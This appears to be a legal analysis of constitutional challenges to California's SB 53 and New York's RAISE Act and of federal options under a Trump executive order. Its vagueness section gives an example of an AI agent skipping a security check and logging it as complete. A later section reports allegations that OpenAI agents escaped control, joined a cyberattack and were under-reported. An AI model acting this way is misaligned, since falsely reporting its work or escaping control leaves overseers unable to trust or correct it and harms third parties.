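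A state law that favours local businesses over competitors from elsewhere is almost always invalid. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the same thresholds for computing power and revenue wherever a developer is based, and several of the largest developers are headquartered in California. A challenger might have a stronger case against New York's exemption for academic research at accredited colleges in the state, since a Massachusetts university that ran a frontier model in New York would not qualify. But few universities can afford to train a model on this scale, and a court could fix the problem by widening the exemption.

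A law that treats everyone alike can still fail the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had told a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona instead of at its plant 31 miles away in California, which would have required a new plant costing about $200,000. The state mainly wanted high-quality fruit to carry Arizona's name. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower and said a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

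The burden of SB 53 and the RAISE Act is mostly the cost of writing and filing documents, and the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Trump's complaint about fifty sets of rules is a better argument in principle, but these two acts are a poor example because their requirements overlap. A framework written to New York's slightly stricter wording would probably satisfy California too, and a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The local benefit to weigh against the burden is the prevention of mass deaths, which is more important than the melon labeling at issue in Pike v. Bruce Church.

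*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) made a different commerce argument much harder to win. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in pens too small to turn around in. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so the producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in places like Iowa. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is almost automatically invalid because it controls business practices elsewhere.

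The producers' *Pike* claim also failed, by five votes to four. Some justices in the majority thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections, while others thought the producers had not alleged a substantial enough burden. Six justices would still use the *Pike* test in a suitable case, so the Justice Department could bring a *Pike* claim against SB 53, though it would have little chance of success.

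Even after *Ross*, a state may not directly regulate a transaction that takes place entirely outside its borders. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that required a royalty whenever a Californian resold a work of art, even if the sale happened in New York.

SB 53 could face the same problem because it has no territorial clause. Suppose a large developer trains a frontier model in Texas, uses it only in its Texas offices and does no business in California. Read literally, SB 53 would require that company to publish a framework and regularly send California summaries of the risks from its internal use of the model. California courts presume that state statutes do not govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly says so, so they would probably read such a limit into SB 53. The RAISE Act's territorial clause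 largely avoids this problem. The example is also unlikely, since nearly every large developer sells to customers in both states.

The Texas example fits the order's category because California would have no power to demand the report at all. The *Pike* argument and the complaint about fifty sets of rules fit it badly because they concern the burden a law imposes, often in combination with other states' laws, and would apply equally to a law that required no disclosure. Commerce could cite that burden under section 4's general instruction to identify onerous laws, but it does not show that the manner of disclosure is unconstitutional.

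### When disclosure takes a trade secret

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that rule to the states. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so the objection that a state takes property by requiring publication concerns the disclosure itself and fits the order's category well.

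In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Federal law required pesticide makers to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data before they could sell a product. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets in that data, and the Court held that disclosing secrets submitted in that period would be a taking. Disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the terms was not a taking, because companies knew the agency might disclose it and had accepted that in exchange for permission to sell.

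*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is the companies' best precedent. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish the lists if that could benefit public health. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, ruled for the companies. The lead opinion did not accept that Massachusetts could demand the recipes as a condition of selling cigarettes. It required "more than a possible beneficial effect" before a state could destroy valuable secrets. The decision does not bind courts in California or New York.

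The Ninth Circuit was more favourable to the state in *Stolfi*, its 2025 ruling on Oregon's drug-price law. According to PYMNTS, the law covers medicines that cost more than $100 a month or have risen steeply in price, and lets Oregon publish trade secrets only if doing so is in the public interest. The drug makers' trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" protected expectations in their trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that PhRMA believes the Ninth Circuit was wrong to hold that they do.

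On that account, *Stolfi* helps California less with AI than with medicines, because developers had few rules to follow when they built their first frontier models. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should hear the case. The government's answer could show how broadly the Justice Department reads the Takings Clause when a state demands commercial information.

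### xAI's trade-secret claim against AB 2013

AB 2013, the training-data law, has no exception for trade secrets. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of xAI's data sets and its methods for cleaning them. xAI argues that rivals who learned the sources would acquire any they were missing. It also says it began this work in early 2023, before the bill was introduced.

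xAI offers two theories. The bolder one is that AB 2013 takes its property outright, because the right to exclude others is the essence of a secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knew of no company that had won a trade-secret case on that theory. The more conventional one uses the three factors from *Penn Central* (1978): the economic damage to the owner, the character of the government's action, and whether the owner had reasonable expectations when it invested.

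Hattingh doubted that theory as well. A developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how, and he thought it unreasonable to expect a new industry to stay unregulated. He conceded that the public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in food ingredients, and that disclosure to regulators alone might satisfy part of the public's interest in training data. Sokhansanj added that xAI's claim could be stronger because AB 2013 applies to models released before its enactment.

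Judge Bernal ruled against xAI in March 2026 at an earlier step, because the company had not identified its secrets specifically enough. According to PPC Land (2026), xAI acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' data sets overlap, and it never alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. But Bernal accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

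The ruling therefore does not establish that a state may force a company to publish a genuine trade secret. xAI can return to court with specific evidence, but it will have to explain why its summary would reveal more than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted.

xAI's speech and property claims also pull against each other. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, notes that at the February hearing xAI compared training data to ingredients when it argued about trade secrets. That comparison brings the company closer to *Reilly*, but it also makes a training-data summary look like an ingredient label, which is ordinary commercial speech.

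### How redaction changes the argument

Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims. Hattingh also thinks these laws are safer from such claims than AB 2013, partly because they allow redaction and partly because the public has a more pressing interest in preventing major loss of life than in training data.

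xAI has given the states some help here. In its motion, xAI says it published a limited disclosure on 30 December 2025 that "does not reveal its trade secrets". The document it cites is its "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework". The company has in effect told a court that it can publish a document of this kind and keep its secrets.

Suppose a developer redacts its method for detecting attempts to steal model weights, and the state attorney general seeks a penalty, arguing that the framework is incomplete. Neither act creates a separate procedure for such disputes, so a judge would decide, probably after reading the full text in private. If the method is a trade secret and the redaction is no wider than necessary, the statute permits it and the state has taken nothing. If it isn't a trade secret, the developer has no property for the state to take. In most disputes, then, deciding whether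 the statute permits the redaction will also settle the constitutional claim.

A developer that does not want to wait for a judge still faces some risk. It might publish the method to avoid a possible penalty of $1 million or more, and it could not make the information secret again. A court might also read "necessary" too narrowly and order a company to reveal part of a real secret. The company would then have a good reason to challenge that order, but the mistake would not make the whole publication duty unconstitutional.

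The right to redact does not cover reports that go only to officials. Filing a confidential report does not destroy a trade secret, but publishing the report or sharing it carelessly could, and New York's weaker confidentiality rules leave the state more exposed to a takings claim than California. New York can reply, under *Monsanto*, that developers will know these terms before they file anything in 2027. A developer could answer, under *Reilly*, that the state cannot make it give up a secret as a condition of doing business. Even then, sharing a report with another agency that keeps it confidential would probably not be a taking.

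### Vagueness

Under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, a law must give people fair notice of what it requires and must not be so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts usually tolerate vaguer wording in business regulations with civil penalties than in criminal laws, but they expect more precision when a law affects speech.

xAI objected that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and that nobody could tell whether a "high-level summary" should be 100 words or 100 pages. The summary must cover twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, so xAI also feared that officials might demand more.

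Judge Bernal was not persuaded on the record before him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes him as saying that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity standing alone", but that a precise list of topics follows it. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" easily throughout its complaint. Ninth Circuit precedent allows criteria with no list of factors, so he thought an incomplete list was probably clear enough. He left open whether AB 2013 covers all the data used to develop a model or only the data used to train it, because answering that required more evidence.

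By that standard, "catastrophic risk" is fairly clear. The definition sets numerical thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage, and lists the kinds of incident that count. "Foreseeable", "material" and "meaningful human oversight" are less precise, but judges routinely apply such terms.

A challenger could cite *Johnson v. United States* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a part of a federal sentencing law that made judges imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was. A developer assessing catastrophic risk also has to imagine events that have not happened. But the Court distinguished laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, and a developer assesses a real model with tests it chose. The comparison with *Johnson* would be stronger if a state penalized a company only because officials disagreed with its risk estimate.

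Most of the definition of "critical safety incident" is also clear. The exception is the deception category, which depends on what counts as "deceptive techniques" and as "materially increased" catastrophic risk. If an AI agent skips a security check and records it as complete, one engineer might call that deception and another an ordinary error. They could also disagree about how much the episode increases catastrophic risk, and neither act specifies a baseline or a method of measurement.

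A company that guesses wrong could face a civil penalty for failing to report. The exemption for reasonable good-faith statements does not clearly help, because it protects only what a company says. New York's reasonable-belief standard gives some protection against honest mistakes, and DIGIT could clarify the category by giving examples in a rule. SB 53's deception category is a little more open to this objection, because California's officials have no such general rulemaking power.

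Uncertainty would not be a defence, but a developer in doubt can file a short report explaining why it is unsure. A court would therefore probably wait for an actual enforcement dispute before finding the category too vague, and Commerce would struggle to show in advance that the category "would violate" the Constitution.

### The strongest objection to each duty

| Duty | Best objection outside the First Amendment | Strength |
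|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Trade secrets, if officials reject a redaction | Weak: a judge can protect a genuine secret under the statute |
| Publish a basic transparency report | Interstate commerce | Very weak: the report accompanies a model offered to outsiders and costs little |
| Summarize risk assessments | Vagueness of "catastrophic risk" | Weak, unless officials penalize honest differences in judgement |
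| Send summaries on internal use | Interstate commerce under SB 53; trade secrets under the RAISE Act | Weak, except for a company with no real connection to California |
| Report incidents that cause harm | Trade secrets, if officials pass the report on | Weak: officials can keep it confidential |
| Report a model's deception | Vagueness | Moderate: the best of these objections |
| File an ownership statement (RAISE Act only) | Interstate commerce | Very weak: it applies only to developers active in New York |

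If a court found the deception category too vague, it could strike that category and leave the rest of the reporting duty in force.

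## How the Commerce and Justice Departments could classify the two laws

Neither department appears to have classified SB 53 or the RAISE Act by early December 2026. Commerce missed its March deadline for publishing a list, and no established news outlet seems to have reported one since. If Commerce does publish a list, it could most easily include the two laws by calling them onerous without placing them in either named category, because that requires no constitutional finding. The Justice Department can act without a list, but it would probably need a developer to sue first for a free speech claim.

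### The agencies' record since December 2025

Only the Justice Department met its deadline under the order. It set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, a day early, according to WLF.

Commerce fell behind in March. Its broadband agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), was due to explain how states could spend leftover broadband money and which states might be ineligible. On 6 March the head of NTIA said this would take longer, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported. Commerce also missed the 11 March deadline for publishing its evaluation of state laws. More than a month later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that the evaluation was still unpublished and that Commerce had not responded to questions.

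*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, confirmed on 29 April that there was no public list. WLF wrote the same on 22 June. Later reporting is less direct but consistent with this. On 30 June the head of NTIA, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that her agency had made "no final decision" on tying broadband money to AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). At the end of September, states were still waiting for guidance on the leftover broadband money.

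Some websites give a different account. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, Commerce published its assessment on 11 March and named Colorado's AI Act and SB 53 as onerous. Axios, Cooper and colleagues, and WLF all contradict this, so any citation of a March list needs a copy of the Commerce document to support it.

The Justice Department has less of a record than the Colorado case suggests. WLF counts the case as the Task Force's first win, but Cooper and colleagues note that the department's announcement did not mention the Task Force. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement on the day the department intervened, and both he and the governor had already expressed reservations about the act, so the department did not have to persuade a judge that the act was unconstitutional. California and New York would probably resist more.

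In mid-June, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld money. This is hard to reconcile with the Colorado intervention, unless the reporters counted only lawsuits the government filed itself.

Andy Jung, who wrote the WLF commentary, thinks the administration has shifted its attention to Congress. In March the White House released a four-page framework of legislative priorities, which asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Axios also reported that White House officials called legislators in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills. Neither approach needs a Commerce list, and a list would commit Commerce to written reasons that a state could challenge. The delay may therefore be partly deliberate, though officials have not said so.

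### Commerce's four options

Section 4 of the order also lets Commerce identify state laws that promote AI innovation, which gives it four options for each law. Commerce can classify SB 53 and the RAISE Act differently.

| Option | What Commerce would have to find | Effect under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law off the list | Nothing | No broadband penalty for that law; Justice can still sue |
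| List it under the compelled-disclosure category | A disclosure duty "would violate" the Constitution | The state becomes a target for the broadband penalty; Commerce may refer the law to the Task Force |
| List it as onerous on other grounds | The law is onerous and conflicts with the policy in section 2 | The same |
| Name it as a law that promotes innovation | The law promotes innovation consistent with section 2 | None |

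The table omits the truthful-outputs category because neither law sets rules for what a model tells its users.

### Leaving the laws off the list

The White House deleted its criticism of SB 53 from the order before Trump signed it, which is some evidence that the law has become a lower priority. Early predictions also focused on other laws. A commentator quoted by S&P Global thought the most likely targets included Colorado's act and an Illinois law on biometric data.

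Some of the companies with the heaviest duties have also come to accept laws of this kind. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Rebecca Kern says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the legislation in New York and Illinois, so a federal bill modelled on those laws would meet less industry resistance. OpenAI's Chris Lehane uses the term "reverse federalism" for this approach, in which states pass matching laws that together create a national standard before Congress acts. Commerce would look odd calling a law onerous while the companies that have to obey it were recommending it to Congress.

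But Kern was not talking about SB 53, which OpenAI lobbied against. Two large companies that can easily afford compliance staff may also have reason to welcome a rule that is expensive for a competitor, although both acts exempt smaller developers from the heaviest duties.

The White House has said it will not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to the Associated Press. A defender of SB 53 could call its ban on false safety statements consumer protection, but that label fits poorly for reports about catastrophic risk that go only to an emergency agency.

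If Commerce publishes a list without these laws, that does not mean it has found them constitutional. The omission could reflect politics, a lack of time or a plan to leave frontier safety to Congress.

### Listing them under the compelled-disclosure category

The most direct evidence of official hostility to SB 53 is still the passage the White House deleted from the November 2025 draft. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* tells companies to watch how broad the evaluation is. A broad evaluation could easily include both acts.

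Commerce's delay has helped its case against SB 53. In March it would have had to rely mainly on *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*. Since *Sanchez*, a reasonable Commerce lawyer could also argue that SB 53's summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments have the same defect the Ninth Circuit found in SB 261's climate-risk reports.

The delay did not help as much with New York, where *Sanchez* is not binding and Judge Cronan has since dismissed X's suit over social media reports.

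One unconstitutional duty may be enough to list a whole law, because the category covers any law that compels a disclosure in an unconstitutional manner. A careful entry would still name the duty. If Commerce objected only to the risk summaries, California could amend or suspend that requirement and ask Commerce to remove SB 53 from the list. An entry that objected to SB 53 as a whole would give the legislature no such option, and would include duties that are almost certainly valid, such as publishing a model's release date.

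### Calling them onerous on other grounds

Two members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, have already made this kind of argument against New York. S&P Global reports that they wrote a letter objecting that the RAISE Act's broad reach makes the state a "de facto national regulator". This objection does not depend on whether any disclosure violates the First Amendment, so it belongs under section 4's general instruction.

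The complaint has some merit, since a developer will not write one safety framework for New Yorkers and another for everyone else. But the letter's argument applies better to California's law, because the RAISE Act has a territorial clause and SB 53 does not. S&P Global describes the RAISE Act as creating audit requirements, but the current text requires no outside audit.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft in June 2026 that supports a similar position. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Obernolte, a Republican, was willing to accept duties much like California's as long as the federal government imposed them. Commerce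 could likewise call SB 53 onerous because it is a state law, without objecting to what it requires.

The draft might have left parts of SB 53 in place. WLF notes that the draft left states free to regulate "post-deployment activities", including the deployment and distribution of AI systems. California could argue that the transparency report requirement survives because it is triggered by releasing a model, but would have more trouble defending summaries about models that a company uses only internally.

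Congress has not settled the matter. Obernolte later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored, to make testing and auditing rules uniform nationwide. On 19 November Trahan proposed revisions that would preserve stronger state laws and create an Office of AI Security inside Commerce, according to Broadband Breakfast. Commerce, which is supposed to identify onerous state safety laws, might therefore also enforce a federal safety law.

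This option is the easiest for Commerce to defend, but a good entry would still need some estimate of the burden. Because the two acts largely overlap, Commerce could not simply add their full costs and present the total as the cost of a patchwork.

### Praising them as good for innovation

No federal official appears to have proposed identifying either act as a law that promotes AI innovation. Commerce could praise SB 53's planned public computing cluster, which could help researchers and start-ups that cannot afford their own computing power, while criticizing the law's reporting duties. The best argument for the RAISE Act is Lehane's, that matching state laws give developers something close to a single standard. But a law that exempts companies from existing rules while they test new products would fit the description much better than either act.

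### A federal disclosure standard and the speech objection

In Section 6 of the order, Trump asks the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The First Amendment restricts federal agencies as well as states, so if every compelled disclosure about AI safety were unconstitutional, that standard would be too. Defenders of the state laws can add that the FTC wants companies to tell users what their systems prioritize.

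Critics can partly answer this by noting that the FCC only has to decide whether to adopt a standard, and could choose one that requires developers to disclose facts, such as how they tested their models, but not opinions about catastrophe. The administration's inconsistency also would not bind a court. A developer that objects to SB 53 never agreed to section 6 and keeps its First Amendment rights regardless of what the President wants from the FCC.

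The argument therefore defeats the blanket claim that states may not compel AI safety disclosures, but it does little to answer the narrower objection that states may not compel opinions about risk.

A reviewer can test this by asking whether Commerce would still object if Congress enacted the disputed duty word for word. If not, the objection is about which government should regulate AI, and the duty does not belong in the compelled-disclosure category on free speech grounds. If Commerce would still object, it may have a First Amendment argument, which would also apply to the catastrophic-risk disclosures in the June House draft.

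### A lawsuit by the Justice Department itself

The Justice Department could sue California or New York directly, but it would have trouble making a First Amendment claim. The right not to speak belongs to developers, and courts normally let people assert only their own rights. Courts make exceptions when something prevents the rights-holder from suing, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to sue.

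The federal government also needs legal authority to bring such a case. In *United States v. Mattson* (1979), it sued Montana officials over conditions at a state institution for people with intellectual disabilities. The Ninth Circuit held that the government could not sue to protect the residents' constitutional rights without a statute authorizing it. Congress authorized such suits the following year, but no similar statute appears to let the Attorney General sue a state over a company's freedom of speech.

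The Justice Department has a stronger basis for suing when it asserts the federal government's own interests. It can argue that federal law preempts a state law, as it did against Arizona's immigration law in 2012, but Congress has passed no statute on frontier safety documents for SB 53 to conflict with. It could also argue that the acts obstruct interstate commerce, citing *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the government seek an order against a railway strike. That precedent might allow the department to sue, but its commerce claim would still be weak on the merits.

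WLF also argues that litigation is a poor way to deal with fifty states, because each lawsuit can challenge only one law and is likely to be long and complex.

### Joining a developer's lawsuit

Intervening in a developer's lawsuit avoids much of the difficulty because the developer brings the speech claim. xAI's complaint against Colorado raised free speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection claims, but the Justice Department's own complaint raised only equal protection, according to Cooper and colleagues.

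The choice is probably explained by 42 U.S.C. § 2000h-2, which lets the Attorney General intervene in equal protection cases about race, colour, religion, sex or national origin after certifying that the case is of general public importance. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not treat people differently on any of those grounds, so to join a challenge to either law, the department would have to persuade a judge under the ordinary rules on intervention. It would also need its own standing if it sought more than the developer did.

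Intervention also requires a developer to sue, and none appears to have challenged either act. xAI is the obvious candidate because it has already sued over AB 2013 and Colorado's act. Cooper and colleagues expect the Colorado intervention to encourage other companies to sue, since they now know that the federal government may support them. A challenge to the RAISE Act could come soon because a company can sometimes sue before it is penalized.

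### Filing a brief

The option that takes the fewest resources is filing a brief in a case brought by someone else. Under 28 U.S.C. § 517, the Attorney General can send lawyers to represent the interests of the United States in any federal or state court. In a federal appeal, the government can file an amicus brief without permission if it meets the deadline. It does not need standing, and it can make a First Amendment argument that it could not bring as a claim.

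The Justice Department had an obvious opportunity to take a position in *xAI v. Bonta*, the first appeal about an AI disclosure law. Cooper and colleagues mention the case in their April alert without describing any federal role, but the parties were still filing briefs in July. The Ninth Circuit docket, No. 26-1591, would show whether the department took a position. A federal brief would be good evidence of how the administration reads the compelled-disclosure category. The lack of one would be weaker evidence, because the department often stays out of private cases it cares about.

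A brief has less force than a lawsuit. The judges can ignore it, and the government cannot appeal if its side loses.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A court could also consider whether SB 53 is constitutional if California enforced the law and the developer raised a First Amendment defence. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that about 700 AI agents took part in an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

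The heading of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The case could still involve SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can use a violation of another statute to prove one. Readers can check whether the case could test SB 53 by looking for §§ 22757.10 to 22757.16 in the body of the complaint.

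Bonta accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while it missed signs that agents had escaped. If he relied on SB 53, the closest provisions would be the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk and the duty to follow a published framework. Neither provision requires disclosure, so OpenAI's defence might not resolve the compelled-disclosure question.

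The gap between 80 incidents and 27 looks more like a reporting failure, although many of the 80 may not have qualified as reportable under SB 53's narrow definition. For those that did, the law requires a confidential report to state officials, not a public announcement.

The choice of laws also affects the size of the penalties. Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, compared with up to $1 million per violation under SB 53. But broader laws apply to businesses of every kind, so a federal ban on AI-specific state laws might not affect them. The June House draft would have preserved state laws "of general applicability".

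If OpenAI defended itself by challenging SB 53, the Justice Department could file a brief in the San Francisco court. Federal lawyers would then be supporting a company accused of losing control of its AI agents, and the administration might prefer a different case.

### The broadband money at stake

A listing would put the state's share of the leftover "non-deployment" funds at risk. In September 2026, NTIA invited states to propose connections for homes and businesses that earlier plans had missed. Those connections will use up part of the $21 billion remaining nationally.

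Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) quotes an estimate by Michael Santorelli of New York Law School that the new round could cost between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion. If he is right, roughly $12 billion to $15 billion would remain for other purposes. NTIA's provisional count of eligible locations was less than half of Santorelli's upper figure, so more money might remain.

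Neither state's exposure is certain, but both have rough limits. In 2023, NTIA allocated about $1.86 billion to California and $665 million to New York. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that California has since accepted $1.4 billion to build networks. That leaves at most about $460 million, before administrative costs and the new round. New York's exposure must be less than $665 million, because network construction comes out of the same allocation.

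The condition does not appear to be in force. According to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated to senators in February that states would keep the leftover money, but it was unclear how Commerce would apply the order. In September, NTIA left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported. The new round could take 277 days if each stage runs to its limit, so the guidance might not arrive until mid-2027.

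NTIA is under pressure to move faster. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators from both parties, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, had written to Lutnick and Roth asking for guidance. A condition that delayed the money further could annoy the administration's allies as well as its opponents.

California could also lose federal funding over a different law. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reports that California has enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016. The order penalizes a state that has onerous laws on Commerce's list, so if the list included SB 53 and another California law, repealing SB 53 alone would not end the penalty.

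### Legal doubts about the funding condition

Congress created the broadband programme and did not make the money depend on a state's AI laws. Representative Doris Matsui of California made this objection to Roth at the June hearing, according to Roll Call, and she is co-sponsoring a bill to repeal the order. California could cite *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit held that the President could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authority from Congress. Commerce would have to find that authority in the broadband statute.

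A condition on federal money must also relate to the purpose of the programme. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because young people driving home drunk make roads less safe. The order tells NTIA to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband networks. A commentator quoted on longform.social thought this explanation would raise "the most interesting legal question".

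SB 53 is a particularly awkward law to penalize through broadband grants. Roth told the House subcommittee that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", and perhaps they do, in the sense that people need a good connection to use AI services. But a rural household's connection works equally well whether or not OpenAI publishes a safety framework.

States would have more trouble arguing that the condition is coercive. When the Supreme Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), states stood to lose Medicaid funding worth more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget. A one-time loss of a few hundred million dollars is small compared with the budgets of California and New York.

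There may also be a procedural problem. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) discusses an opinion by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, on NTIA's earlier changes to the programme, and describes a gap in NTIA's compliance with the Act. If the AI condition is also a rule, NTIA would have to submit it to Congress.

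A state would probably have to wait for NTIA to impose the condition or refuse money before it could sue. Courts usually review only agency actions that have legal consequences, and a Commerce list has none by itself. California might also take the money and keep its law. It has already accepted the $1.4 billion for new networks while saying it still wants to enforce its net neutrality rules, though critics of the deal feared the federal conditions would nullify them.

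### Checking a published classification

Someone who comes across a federal classification of either act should check five things:

- **Source.** Find the Commerce document. A wiki entry or an article that merely predicts a listing is not enough.
- **Provision.** Look for a section number. An objection to SB 53 "as a whole" probably covers duties that no court would strike down.
- **Category.** See whether Commerce claims that a disclosure would violate the Constitution or only that the law is a burden. Complaints about fifty sets of rules normally support the second claim.
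- **Precedent.** Check that the cases come from the right circuit, such as *Sanchez* for SB 53 and *Sorrell* for the RAISE Act.
- **Text.** Make sure that the entry on New York uses the amended §§ 1420 to 1429. A reference to a ban on deploying dangerous models means that the writer used the repealed version.

An entry that met this standard might cite § 22757.12(c)(2) of SB 53, list it in the compelled-disclosure category, and include an argument based on *Sanchez* that the provision forces large developers to publish opinions about catastrophic risk.
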